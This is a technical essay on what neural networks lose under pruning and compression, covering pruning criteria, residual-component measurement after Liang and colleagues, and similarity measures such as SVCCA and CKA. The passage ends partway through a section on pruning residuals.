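# What neural networks lose when they are pruned or compressed

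## What compression removes and what it can mean to lose knowledge

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence, are its activations. In the simplest case, the weights form a matrix W, the layer receives a list of inputs x, and its activations are the product Wx. Whatever a trained network has learned about birds or French grammar is stored in its weights and affects its output through its activations.

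Large networks need a lot of hardware to run because they have so many weights. A language model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so it needs at least five high-end graphics processors (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*). Compression makes a trained network smaller. Engineers usually judge the result by an average, such as accuracy on a test set or, for language models, perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. These averages often change very little, but a network's behavior can change in particular ways even when its average stays the same, so researchers also compare the original and compressed networks answer by answer or layer by layer.

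### Three ways to discard information

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes entire rows, channels or layers, leaving a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero. The 2:4 pattern lies between the two kinds of pruning and requires two of every four consecutive weights to be zero, which some Nvidia chips can exploit. Coarser pruning does more harm. Frantar and Alistarh note that current methods can easily zero 90% of the individual weights in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but that removing more than half of its columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with long retraining.

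Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so a weight of 0.237 might become 0.25. Most weights change slightly, and only those that round to zero stop having any effect.

Low-rank truncation works on the matrix as a whole. It uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component takes the part of the input along one direction, scales it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. Truncation keeps the components with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Keeping the 512 largest components of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix reduces the numbers stored from about 16.8 million to about 4.2 million.

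Engineers can combine these operations. Frantar and Alistarh applied both 50% sparsity and 4-bit quantization to OPT-175B, an open language model from Meta, and perplexity hardly rose. Whichever operations they use, as long as a layer remains, its matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change that compression made. Anyone with both the original and compressed networks can feed them the same input and compare them layer by layer.

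Distillation also produces small networks, but it does so by training a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an old one, the teacher. The student's weights do not start from the teacher's, so there is no ΔW between them, and the student may learn things that the teacher never knew. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, examined a chain of image classifiers of identical design, each of which learned both from its predecessor and from the labelled images. Later generations usually had fewer gaps than earlier ones when measured against the newest network in the chain. A difference between teacher and student can therefore be a gain, so we cannot treat it as a record of what was removed. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model whose developers combined structured pruning with distillation, and an ability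 missing from such a model could have been lost at either stage.

### What retraining puts back

After pruning a network, people usually adjust the weights that remain. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Reconstruction trains one small part of the pruned network at a time to reproduce the original network's activations at that point. Retraining trains the whole pruned network on true labels, which for a language model are the actual next words of a text.

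Reconstruction can undo a good deal of damage with little data. After Wagner and colleagues zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, its perplexity was 9.14. Reconstruction on 2,048 text samples lowered it to 7.68, while retraining a small set of added weights took 131,072 samples to reach 7.70. So part of the harm from pruning comes from a mismatch between the zeros and the remaining weights, which can be repaired by adjusting those weights.

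Long retraining raises a different problem, because the network may be learning its abilities afresh. To test this, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a network of the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), pruned half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They also trained networks of the same reduced shape from random starting weights, one on the 50 billion tokens and one on all 250 billion. Unstructured pruning gave an average accuracy of 68.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the short run from scratch and 67.2% for the long one. With Minitron-width, a method that removes channels, the figures were 66.3%, 59.9% and 67.5%.

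Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning passes on knowledge that extra data cannot fully replace, while training from scratch can match coarse pruning. Their own results look less clear-cut. FLAP, another method that removes channels, stayed ahead of the long run from scratch (66.5% against 65.1%), and SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern fell slightly behind it (66.7% against 67.1%). The leads are also only a point or so. The comparison does show that a network of this size can learn a great deal from scratch with 50 billion tokens. If a heavily retrained network still has an ability, the ability may have survived pruning or been learned again in retraining, and a test score does not show which happened. The clearest evidence about what pruning removes therefore comes from networks that have not been retrained.

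### How pruning methods choose what to cut

Magnitude pruning, the oldest common rule, removes the weights closest to zero. It works well on many smaller networks but badly on large language models. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

A weight multiplies an input, so its effect depends on the size of both. In large language models, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than is typical, and a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight on a small input. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a pruning method called Wanda that takes this into account. Wanda runs a sample of text through the network (128 sequences in the paper's experiments) and records the norm of each input, which is the square root of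 its summed squares over the sample. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's absolute value by that norm. Among the weights that feed each output, it then removes those with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged. At 50% sparsity, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA averaged 54.2% accuracy over seven tasks with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the original network.

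SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, looks for which weights to set to zero, and what values to give the remaining weights, so that the layer's output on the sample text changes as little as possible. An exact solution is impractical to compute for large layers, so SparseGPT works through the matrix column by column and, after each removal, adjusts weights further along the same row to compensate.

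Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, put all three methods on one scale. If the weights change by ΔW, the layer's activations change by ΔWx. The average squared size of that change, over the inputs the layer receives, is what they call the perturbation energy:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^{\top})$$

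Here Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each input, and its other entries hold the mean product of each pair of inputs. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix, which sums the damage over all the layer's outputs. Magnitude pruning minimises this quantity as if Σ were the identity matrix, with all inputs equally large and unrelated to each other. Wanda uses the true diagonal but treats the other entries as zero. SparseGPT approximately minimises the full expression.

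Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, whose inputs have mean squares of 0.01 and 4. Removing the first weight changes the unit's output by a mean square of 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025, and removing the second changes it by 0.2² × 4 = 0.16. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight because it is smaller, even though that causes 64 times as much squared error. Wanda would remove the first because it scores the second 8 times higher. Squaring that ratio gives the same factor of 64.

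When the inputs are correlated, the error from removing several weights is no longer the sum of the errors from removing each one, and adjusting a surviving weight can compensate for a removed one. Suppose the second input is always exactly 20 times the first, which fits the mean squares above. Deleting the weight of 0.2 and raising the other from 0.5 to 4.5 would then leave the output unchanged. Wanda cannot find this solution because it doesn't measure how pairs of inputs are related or change the weights it keeps.

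The formula averages over the inputs in a sample, so rare events count for little. An input that is almost always zero but jumps to 10 once in 10,000 tokens has a mean square of 0.01, the same as the quiet input in the example. Removing its weight of 0.5 produces a mean squared change in the output of only 0.0025, but on that one token the output shifts by 5. Whether real networks keep knowledge in such rarely active inputs has to be tested by experiment. The choice of sample also affects how much is lost. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, using sample text in one language at a time. The network's perplexity on Arabic rose from 13.7 to 19.1 when the sample was Arabic and to 39.8 when it was English.

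The formula also covers one layer at a time, but errors in one layer affect later ones. Gupte and colleagues found that the middle layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, had the lowest perturbation energy of their own but the worst degradation in the features they tracked. They attribute this to damage from earlier layers. Wagner and colleagues similarly found that when they repaired each matrix separately, small errors that looked harmless in one matrix built up into a larger drift later in the network.

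### Four meanings of loss

Researchers who write that compression loses knowledge may mean any of four things. Some of the original network's activations may be impossible to reconstruct from those of the compressed one. Interpretable features, or patterns of inference in which several parts of the input act together, may disappear. The network may give different answers. In the strongest sense, no prompt, probe or repair can recover the knowledge.

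A hypothetical bird classifier shows how these can differ. One of its layers outputs three numbers, one each for the beak, the wings and the brightness of the background. The final step adds the beak and wing numbers and ignores the brightness.

Suppose pruning zeroes the weights that compute brightness. If the other two numbers contain no information about brightness, nobody can reconstruct that activation from the compressed network, but the network still gives the same answers.

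Suppose instead that pruning removes only the weight connecting the wing feature to the final step. All three activations are intact, and the wing feature is still there. The classifier now misses birds whose beaks are out of view, but an engineer could fix this by restoring that one weight.

A feature can also seem to vanish when the network has lost nothing. In an example from Liang and colleagues, someone shuffles the order of a layer's outputs and adjusts the next layer to undo the shuffle. An instrument that looks for the beak feature in the first output will no longer find it there, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Pruning alone does not shuffle outputs, but long retraining can rearrange a layer, so a fixed instrument may show a feature as missing when it has only moved.

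Finally, suppose pruning destroys the wing detector itself and nothing else in the network carries the same information. The knowledge can't be recovered, only learned again through further training on pictures of wings. Yet the test score may not change if every bird in the test set shows its beak clearly. This strongest kind of loss is also the hardest to demonstrate in a real network, because a failed attempt at recovery rules out only the methods tried.

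### Noise or knowledge

Early evidence was mixed on whether compression removes anything important. In 2019 Liang and colleagues compressed VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained to identify bird species, and isolated the part of its activations that the compressed network could not reproduce. With 93.3% of the parameters removed, the discarded components "looked like trivial features and noises", which would suggest that compression mostly removes unimportant information. But other researchers compared predictions image by image and found that pruned classifiers changed their answers on particular images even when overall accuracy had barely changed.

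Later work on language models found damage to particular abilities. Kurz and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B factual questions in English that it had to answer from memory, and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The score fell from 38.6 out of 100 for the original network to between 18.3 and 22.4 at 50% sparsity, depending on the pruning method and the language of the sample text. Average performance on English text, measured by perplexity, also worsened, from 10.2 to 14.9 in the best case. That change was a sign of some damage, but nobody could have told from it that the network would lose close to half its score on recalled facts.

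These findings concern different networks and different meanings of loss, and both could be correct. They leave open whether compression discards noise and redundancy or knowledge the network was using. It is also unclear whether knowledge that no longer appears in the network's answers has been deleted or has only become hard to reach.

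## Measuring the part of a layer's activations that the compressed network cannot reproduce

Liang and colleagues measure how well a third network can predict the original network's activations in a layer from those of the compressed network. This avoids two problems with the most direct method, which is to subtract the compressed network's activations from the original's, unit by unit, where a unit is one of the numbers the layer outputs. Subtraction gives a large difference if pruning halves the output of a beak detector, but nothing need be lost, because the next layer could double its weight on that unit. Subtraction also gives large differences when a feature has only moved to another unit.

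They run the same images through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each: x from the compressed network and x* from the original. (In the formula for perturbation energy, x was a layer's input. Here it is the output.) They then train a small network, g, to predict x* from x, while the two networks under study keep their weights. Whatever g fails to predict is the residual component:

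$$x^{\Delta} = x^* - g(x)$$

This measurement doesn't need labelled images. The residual component has the same shape as x*, with one number per unit for each image, so researchers can also draw it as a picture, or subtract it from the original network's activations to see whether accuracy drops.

### Why the prediction runs from compressed to original

When we predict the original layer's activations x* from the compressed layer's activations x, the residual is the part of x* that cannot be reproduced from x. Predicting in the other direction would instead measure the part of x that cannot be reproduced from x*, which can be large even when pruning has added nothing.

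Suppose a unit in the original network adds two independent signals, a and b, with equal variance, and pruning removes the weight on b. The compressed unit now outputs only a. Because a and b are independent, the prediction from compressed to original misses b, which accounts for half the variance of the original unit. In the other direction, g predicts a from the sum a + b. The best linear guess is half the sum, which leaves an error of (a − b)/2, with half the variance of a. The two residuals are therefore proportionally the same size, even though pruning only deleted a signal. The reverse residual includes signals that the original had blended and pruning has separated, noise from damaged earlier layers, and anything the network learned in retraining, none of which is a loss.

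Liang and colleagues used both directions when they compared two image classifiers of unequal strength, AlexNet (56.97% accuracy) and ResNet-34 (73.09%), on the same bird images. They used the term "blind spots" for the parts of ResNet-34's activations that AlexNet's could not reproduce, and "unreliable features" for the parts of AlexNet's activations that ResNet-34's could not reproduce. These names depend on their stated assumption that the stronger network represents the task correctly. That assumption is less safe for a pruned network, because the original may score barely higher and some of its activations may be noise. A residual component could therefore be a blind spot of the compressed network or noise in the original, and the subtraction gives the same number in either case.

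### How g works

If g were a single matrix, it could undo shuffling, rescaling and mixing of units, but nothing more complicated. Liang and colleagues wanted to allow for more complicated relations while keeping track of how much they had allowed. They built g from branches with 0, 1, 2 and up to K non-linear layers. With one non-linear layer it reads:

$$g(x) = W^{(0)}\left[\,x + p^{(1)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathrm{norm}(W^{(1)}x)\right)\right]$$

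First, the matrix W⁽¹⁾ mixes the units of x. Then "norm" divides each result by its standard deviation to make their sizes comparable. ReLU, the only non-linear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. The single number p⁽¹⁾ sets how much of the result is added to x before W⁽⁰⁾ produces the prediction. For a larger K, the x that W⁽¹⁾ multiplies gets an added term of the same kind, with its own matrix and its own p⁽²⁾, and further terms are nested in the same way.

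Training minimises

$$\|g(x)-x^*\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)}\right)^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second penalizes non-linear branches. Without the second term, g could use a non-linear branch for what the plain matrix could handle, and the division between branches would mean little. Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 except for AlexNet, where they used 8.0 because they considered its activations noisy.

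For any one image, each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it. Once that pattern of passing and blocking is fixed, g is just a chain of matrix multiplications, and its output separates exactly into a sum:

$$x^* = x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + \dots + x^{(K)} + x^{\Delta}$$

The component x⁽⁰⁾ is W⁽⁰⁾x, the part that a linear map recovers. Each x⁽ᵏ⁾ has passed through k ReLU layers, and Liang and colleagues call it the k-order consistent part.

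At order 0, where x* equals W⁽⁰⁾x, an engineer could restore the original's behavior at that point by changing the weights of the next layer, without adding computation. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix V in the original, then Vx* equals (VW⁽⁰⁾)x, so the engineer could replace V with VW⁽⁰⁾. Higher orders would need extra layers.

Suppose the original network has a unit that is on only when an image shows both a beak and a wing, while the compressed layer has one unit for beaks and one for wings, each on half the time and independent of the other. The best linear combination of the two accounts for two-thirds of the variance of the "both" unit. A ReLU can supply the rest, because if we shift the beak and wing units so that each averages zero, their sum is positive only when both are on. The compressed layer therefore has all the information in the "both" unit, but a third of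 that unit's variance appears at order 1.

Liang and colleagues describe the non-linear steps as guessing, and concede that counting them is "just a rough approximation of the difficulty of guessing". The split also doesn't fully separate the orders when K is 2 or more, because whether a ReLU in the first-order layer passes or blocks its input depends on everything that reaches it, including the second-order signal. So although x⁽¹⁾ is a term in an exact sum, it is not what a network with only one non-linear layer would have recovered.

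### The measurement on VGG-16

To reduce the residual component to one number, Liang and colleagues take its variance over all units i and all images I:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x^{\Delta}) = \mathbb{E}_{I,i}\left[\left(x^{\Delta}_{I,i} - \mathbb{E}_{I',i'}[x^{\Delta}_{I',i'}]\right)^2\right]$$

The inner average is a single mean for the whole layer. The ratio Var(xΔ)/Var(x*), with both variances defined the same way, is the share of the original's variation that g could not reproduce.

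For their compression experiment, they trained VGG-16 on CUB200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, each cropped to the bird. They compressed the network with Deep Compression, a version of magnitude pruning that Song Han and colleagues published in 2016, and varied its threshold for removing weights to produce networks pruned to different degrees. For each network, they trained g, computed Var(xΔ), and plotted it against the network's accuracy.

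The graph shows accuracy falling as the residual component grows, but this is weak evidence that the residual contains what the network needed. Raising the pruning threshold both lowers accuracy and enlarges the residual, so the two would move together even if the residual were all noise and the harm came from something else, such as a bad match between the surviving weights and the next layer. A better test would compare networks with equal sparsity but different residuals. Deep Compression also normally retrains the surviving weights, so a small residual does not prove that the pruning itself preserved anything.

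For the pruned networks, the paper reports only Var(xΔ), not a ratio. A raw variance is hard to interpret because layers differ widely in scale. In the paper's other experiments, a layer's total variance ranges from about 1.1 in VGG-16 to more than 600 in AlexNet.

### How much two separate training runs differ

A ratio can be compared with the results of those other experiments. Liang and colleagues trained several networks of the same design on the same bird images, starting from different random weights, and predicted the activations of one from those of another. They also split the training images in half and trained one network on each half. The table gives the results as percentages of the total variance. The columns for the separate orders show the variances that Liang and colleagues report, each divided by their sum.

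| Layer | Order 0 | Orders 1 and 2 | Residual, different starting weights | Residual, different training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 82 | 10 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 69 | 19 | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 81 | 7 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 78 | 3 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-34, last convolution | 19 | 4 | 77.6 | 27.5 |

The two VGG-16 layers are the last convolutions of the network's fourth and fifth blocks, and their figures hardly change between the two experiments. The ResNet-34 figures are not reassuring, because networks trained on different images came out far more alike than networks trained on the same images. Liang and colleagues suggest that deep networks overfit small datasets and so learn different representations, but halving the data should make that worse. At least one of the ResNet-34 figures probably reflects how well g trained, as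 well as how much the networks differ.

Ratios of 0.124 and 0.196 are therefore a baseline for VGG-16, because two networks can differ by this much only because they started from different weights. Such networks are about equally accurate. In another of the paper's experiments, two VGG-16 networks with different starting weights classified 43.15% and 42.89% of the birds correctly.

Before any pruning, x equals x* and g can pass it through unchanged, so the ratio is zero, well below the floor. The ratio rises as pruning proceeds. If it is still below 0.124 at conv4-3, the pruned network reproduces the original's layer better than an equally accurate network from a separate run does, so the size of the residual alone is no reason to think that performance on the task has suffered. A ratio of 0.08, for example, does not show that compression destroyed 8% of the network's knowledge.

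A pruned network may still be missing something important, even if its residual is smaller than that of a separately trained network. The separately trained network may have no unit that matches the original's way of recognising a waxwing, but it was also trained on waxwings and has probably found another way, so its residual is large because it does the job differently. The pruned network can lose the original's way without having another to replace it. Predicting each network's activations from the original's would help somewhat to distinguish these cases, since a network with its own way of recognising waxwings should have activations that cannot be predicted from the original's. This test is not conclusive, because deletion can also produce a reverse residual, as the example with a and b showed.

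### Why variance is not importance

Suppose a layer has ten units, each either on (1) or off (0). Nine are on for half the images, independently of one another, so each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The tenth is on for one image in 200, about as often as a single species appears in a collection of 200 species. Its variance is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005. The layer's total variance is about 2.255.

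Suppose pruning removes the tenth unit, whose activations cannot be predicted from the other nine. The residual component is only about 0.2% of the variance, but if the network relied on that unit to recognise the species, it can no longer identify that class. If pruning instead removes one of the nine, and that unit recorded background brightness, which the classifier ignores, the classifier's answers stay the same even though the residual component is 11% of the variance.

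The ratio can also be small when a network loses a whole set of classes. Imagine that a layer has 100 units that are on half the time and 200 rare units, one for each bird species. The common units have a combined variance of 25, and the rare ones have a combined variance of about 1. A network that lost all 200 rare units would have a ratio of 0.038, less than a third of the floor at conv4-3, and might be unable to identify any of the species. This example is simplified, and in a real VGG-16 other units would carry some of the same information, so g could reconstruct part of what was lost. Even so, it shows that we can't generally infer a small loss from a small ratio.

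If we normalise each unit in the ten-unit layer by dividing it by its own standard deviation, every unit has a variance of 1, and losing the rare unit leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained instead of 0.2%. But this also amplifies every other faint signal. A unit that outputs only tiny random fluctuations then accounts for 10% of the variance, and because g can't predict them, they end up in the residual.

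Liang and colleagues do not make clear how they normalised the activations. They assume in a footnote that x and x* have "zero mean and unit variance", without specifying whether this applies to each unit or to the layer as a whole. In either case the variance of x* would be 1. Yet dividing the reported residual variances by the reported ratios gives about 1.3 and 1.1 for the two VGG-16 layers, 3.5 for ResNet-34, and 130 and 615 for AlexNet, so the published variances are on some other scale. Rescaling the whole layer by one constant would not affect the ratios, because the constant cancels, but rescaling each unit separately would matter a great deal, as the rare unit shows. It is therefore unclear from the paper how much weight its ratios give to rarely active units.

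Another remedy keeps the units unchanged and breaks the average down by class. On images of the one affected species, the rare unit should always be on, but g, which has no information about it, predicts its average of 0.005. The squared error is about 0.99 per image. The other nine units contribute 2.25 in total, so the residual's share is about 31% on those images, compared with 0.2% overall. This method needs labels, which Liang and colleagues had but chose not to rely on, and it finds only losses that line up with the chosen classes. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to count interpretable features one at a time, regardless of their variance. These are small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

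### Beside the linear measures: R², SVCCA and CKA

Researchers had other ways of comparing layers in 2019, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set out several on a common footing. Put the original's activations in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the compressed network's in a table Y, and shift every column to average zero. The simplest measure fits X from Y by linear regression:

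$$1 - R^2 = \min_B \frac{\|X - YB\|^2}{\|X\|^2}$$

This is the fraction of variance unexplained. It equals Liang and colleagues' ratio with K set to 0, so their measure is a regression with optional non-linear terms. For both measures, swapping X and Y generally gives a different result.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds a combination of units in each layer such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then finds a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It then averages the correlations, giving directions with little variance as much weight as directions with a lot. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, objected that many low-variance directions in neural networks are "primarily noise". Their version first uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the highest-variance directions, enough to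 account for 99% of each layer's variance, and then applies CCA to those.

In the ten-unit layer, the nine common units account for 99.8% of the variance, so SVCCA's variance cutoff removes the rare unit before the comparison. SVCCA therefore gives a perfect score of 1 even if pruning has deleted that unit.

Raghu and colleagues had good grounds for discarding the low-ranked directions in the network they studied. In a layer of 512 units from an image classifier, they kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. *SVCCA* also describes compressing several top layers in succession, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any effect on performance. But the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with equal numbers of images, so the result doesn't show whether the discarded directions would have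 represented a class that appears once in 200 images.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, starts from pairs of images. For each network, one computes how similar every pair of images looks in that layer, using the dot product of their activations. CKA measures how well the two resulting tables of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. It reduces to

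$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either layer's activations, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues show that it works like CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. A unit that vanishes therefore takes away its squared variance, which makes a rare unit count for even less than in the regression. With the tenth unit gone, the CKA of the ten-unit layer is 0.99998.

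This weighting also explains CKA's success. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the better of two SVCCA scores 15.1%. Separately trained networks agree mostly on a few directions of large variance (about ten in the layer just before the output on CIFAR-10), so a measure that concentrates on those directions will match the layers correctly. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing networks with different starting weights.

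With a pruned network, however, we already know which layer corresponds to which. We need to find what small part might be missing, and CKA is poorly suited to this because the largest directions dominate it. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares pruned image classifiers with their originals and finds that CKA often stays above 0.8 at 40% sparsity while accuracy often falls much more steeply, most of all in vision transformers. The paper interprets this to mean that the core structure of the representation is resilient and that many weights matter only for the last few points of accuracy. The results could also mean that pruning damaged directions that the classifier needed but that CKA barely counts.

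### What depends on g

The residual component is whatever g failed to predict, so it depends on how good g is. At AlexNet's conv5, a g with two non-linear branches left 11.6% of the variance unexplained. The branches accounted for another 19%, so without them the residual could have been as high as 31%, though a linear g trained alone would probably have recovered some of that 19%. At VGG-16's conv5-3, the branches accounted for only 3%, so including them hardly affects the result.

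Giving g more capacity does not always improve the measurement. If the compressed layer still held enough information to work out the entire input image, a sufficiently large g could recover the image, run its own copy of the original network, and output x* exactly. The residual would then be zero even if the compressed network had become useless as a classifier. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a measure of similarity for a related reason. In a network whose every layer is invertible, any two layers share all the information in the input, however differently they represent it. Liang and colleagues keep g small and penalise its non-linear branches to restrict it to information that is easy to extract. Some of what remains in xΔ may therefore still be in the compressed layer, in a form that g was too simple to decode.

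The residual also depends on the number of images. If the compressed layer has at least as many units as there are images, and no image's activations are a linear combination of the others', a linear map can fit any target exactly, so the residual is zero whatever the original layer contains. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result: with so few images, any measure that ignores invertible linear changes to a layer gives every such layer the same score. Liang and colleagues partly avoid this problem when they build g from convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each image supplies many examples. It is safer to compute the residual on images that g was not trained on. Liang and colleagues define the variance over "different input images" but don't specify whether g was trained on them.

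The images used to train g can determine which features count as lost. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise 20 kinds of object, including six kinds of animal. They used g to separate features for the animals from features for everything else, which they expected to find in the residual. Both networks had learned all 20 kinds, so the separation they wanted could only have come from training g on pictures of animals. Similarly, a g trained on common birds may leave a rare bird's features in xΔ even though the compressed layer still has them, because g had no examples from which to learn the mapping.

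Correlations in the training data can also hide a loss. Suppose pruning has removed the bird classifier's wing detector, but a certain beak nearly always appears with a certain wing in the training photographs. The map g can then predict the wing unit well from the beak, so the residual is close to zero. The relation between beaks and wings is stored in g's weights, and the compressed network itself cannot detect a wing. The network will fail on a bird whose head is turned away, but the average residual does not reveal this because g was fitted to photographs in which the beak was visible.

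## What the discarded components look like, and whether looks are evidence

You can't tell what pruning removed from the size of the residual component alone, because a small component can contain something the network needed and a large one can be mostly noise. Liang and colleagues therefore also looked at the component itself.

### How to draw a residual component

The units of a convolutional layer form channels, which are grids of units that all respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image. The ResNet-34 layer that Liang and colleagues compared with AlexNet has 256 channels of 14 by 14 units. Each channel of the residual component is also a 14 by 14 grid, so we can enlarge it to the size of the photograph, draw it as a heat map, and compare it with maps of the same channel in the original activations, x*, and in the reconstruction, g(x).

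Together the three maps show where in the image the reconstruction falls short. The location is approximate, because a unit in a late layer responds to a large patch of the photograph. The maps don't show whether later layers use the channel. They also don't show what pattern it responds to, so we have to guess that from the places where it is active.

Brightness in a residual map can also mislead. Suppose a channel outputs 10 at a bird's beak and 1 on some leaves behind it, and the reconstruction gives 9 and 0. The residual is 1 in both places, so its map shows the beak and the leaves as equally bright, even though the reconstruction kept 90% of the response to the beak. If each map has its own colour scale, both spots will look as bright as the beak does in the map of x*. Residuals also tend to look untidy whatever they contain. Training makes g predict as much of x* as it can, so broad,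 regular patterns usually end up in g(x) and irregular ones are left in the residual.

The main alternative is inversion, which Liang and colleagues mention among earlier methods. It searches for a picture that would produce a layer's activations, either by adjusting the pixels step by step or by training a second network to turn activations into images. Unlike a heat map, inversion can show what kind of pattern is missing, such as a colour or a texture. But the residual component is a difference between two sets of activations, and there may be no photograph that would produce it. It is safer to invert x* and g(x) separately and compare the two pictures. If a waxwing's crest is sharp in the picture from x* and blurred in the one from g(x), the reconstruction has lost detail about the crest.

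An inverted picture, which a network reconstructs from activations, may include details that the activations didn't contain. For example, a network that has learned to draw birds may add a plausible crest. Like a heat map, an inverted picture also doesn't show whether the classifier used a given detail.

### The observation at 93.3%

Liang and colleagues removed 93.3% of VGG-16's parameters and then drew maps, which they included in a figure. In the caption, they wrote that the discarded components "looked like trivial features and noises", but in the main text they treat them as the knowledge that compression had discarded.

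The observation covers one architecture and one dataset. Liang and colleagues do not define "trivial" or report any raters who judged the maps without knowing what they were. They also do not report whether the components discarded from this pruned network were useful for classifying birds.

The figure can show only a small selection. The test set has about 5,800 photographs and the later layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels each, so a single layer produces around three million maps. A feature that pruning removed might matter for only one of the 200 species, and five photographs chosen at random would include that species only about 2.5% of the time. In photographs of other species, the feature would activate weakly or not at all, and its map would look like noise.

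People use visual impressions to decide what to prune. *CNNPruner* (2020) describes a tool in which experts inspect individual filters (the weights that produce a channel) and use what they see to refine their pruning plans. An expert may well recognise a useful filter this way, but failing to recognise anything in a filter is much weaker evidence that it is useless.

### Testing whether a residual is useful

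Liang and colleagues did test whether residual components were useful in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two bird classifiers of unequal strength. They took the part of ResNet-34's activations that AlexNet's could not reproduce and added it to g(x) computed from AlexNet. They trained a new classifier with the same design as AlexNet's upper layers on the sum. It was 16.1% more accurate than one using AlexNet's raw activations.

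This result is less surprising than it sounds. By the definition of the residual component,

$$g(x_{\text{AlexNet}}) + x^{\Delta} = x_{\text{ResNet-34}}$$

so the new classifier was simply receiving ResNet-34's activations. The gain also matches the gap between the two networks, since 73.09% minus 56.97% is 16.12 points. The test does imply that the residual contained knowledge about birds, because g(x) is computed from AlexNet's activations alone and cannot add information about the photograph that they lack. It might still present that information in a form that is easier to classify. A classifier trained on g(x) without the residual would have shown how much of the gain came from that.

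Liang and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction, removing from AlexNet's activations whatever ResNet-34's could not reproduce. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 65.6%. (The starting figure is above AlexNet's original 56.97%, presumably because they had trained a new classifier on the raw activations too.) The removed part was probably mostly noise, since ResNet-34, a much better bird classifier, had no equivalent for it and accuracy improved without it.

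However, some of that improvement may have come from ResNet-34. Suppose AlexNet has a wing channel that also responds to branches, while ResNet-34 can distinguish wings from branches. The prediction from ResNet-34 will contain the wings, and the residual will contain the false responses to branches. Subtracting the residual corrects the channel, but AlexNet could not have made this correction without ResNet-34.

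A third experiment avoids that problem by using two equally strong networks, the VGG-16 pair with different starting weights, which each classified about 43% of the birds correctly. Liang and colleagues used the first network's activations at one layer to predict the second's, then trained the upper layers on the prediction alone. With a purely linear prediction, accuracy was 45.15% at conv4-3 and 44.48% at conv5-2. The corresponding gains for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were mostly below one point. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they would vary between runs. Still, the part of the second network's activations that could not be predicted from the first's seems to have been unnecessary for this task, at least on average.

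### Which residual pruning produces

The pruning residual runs in the same direction as the residual that contained ResNet-34's extra knowledge, so by construction it is a candidate for knowledge the pruned network lacks.

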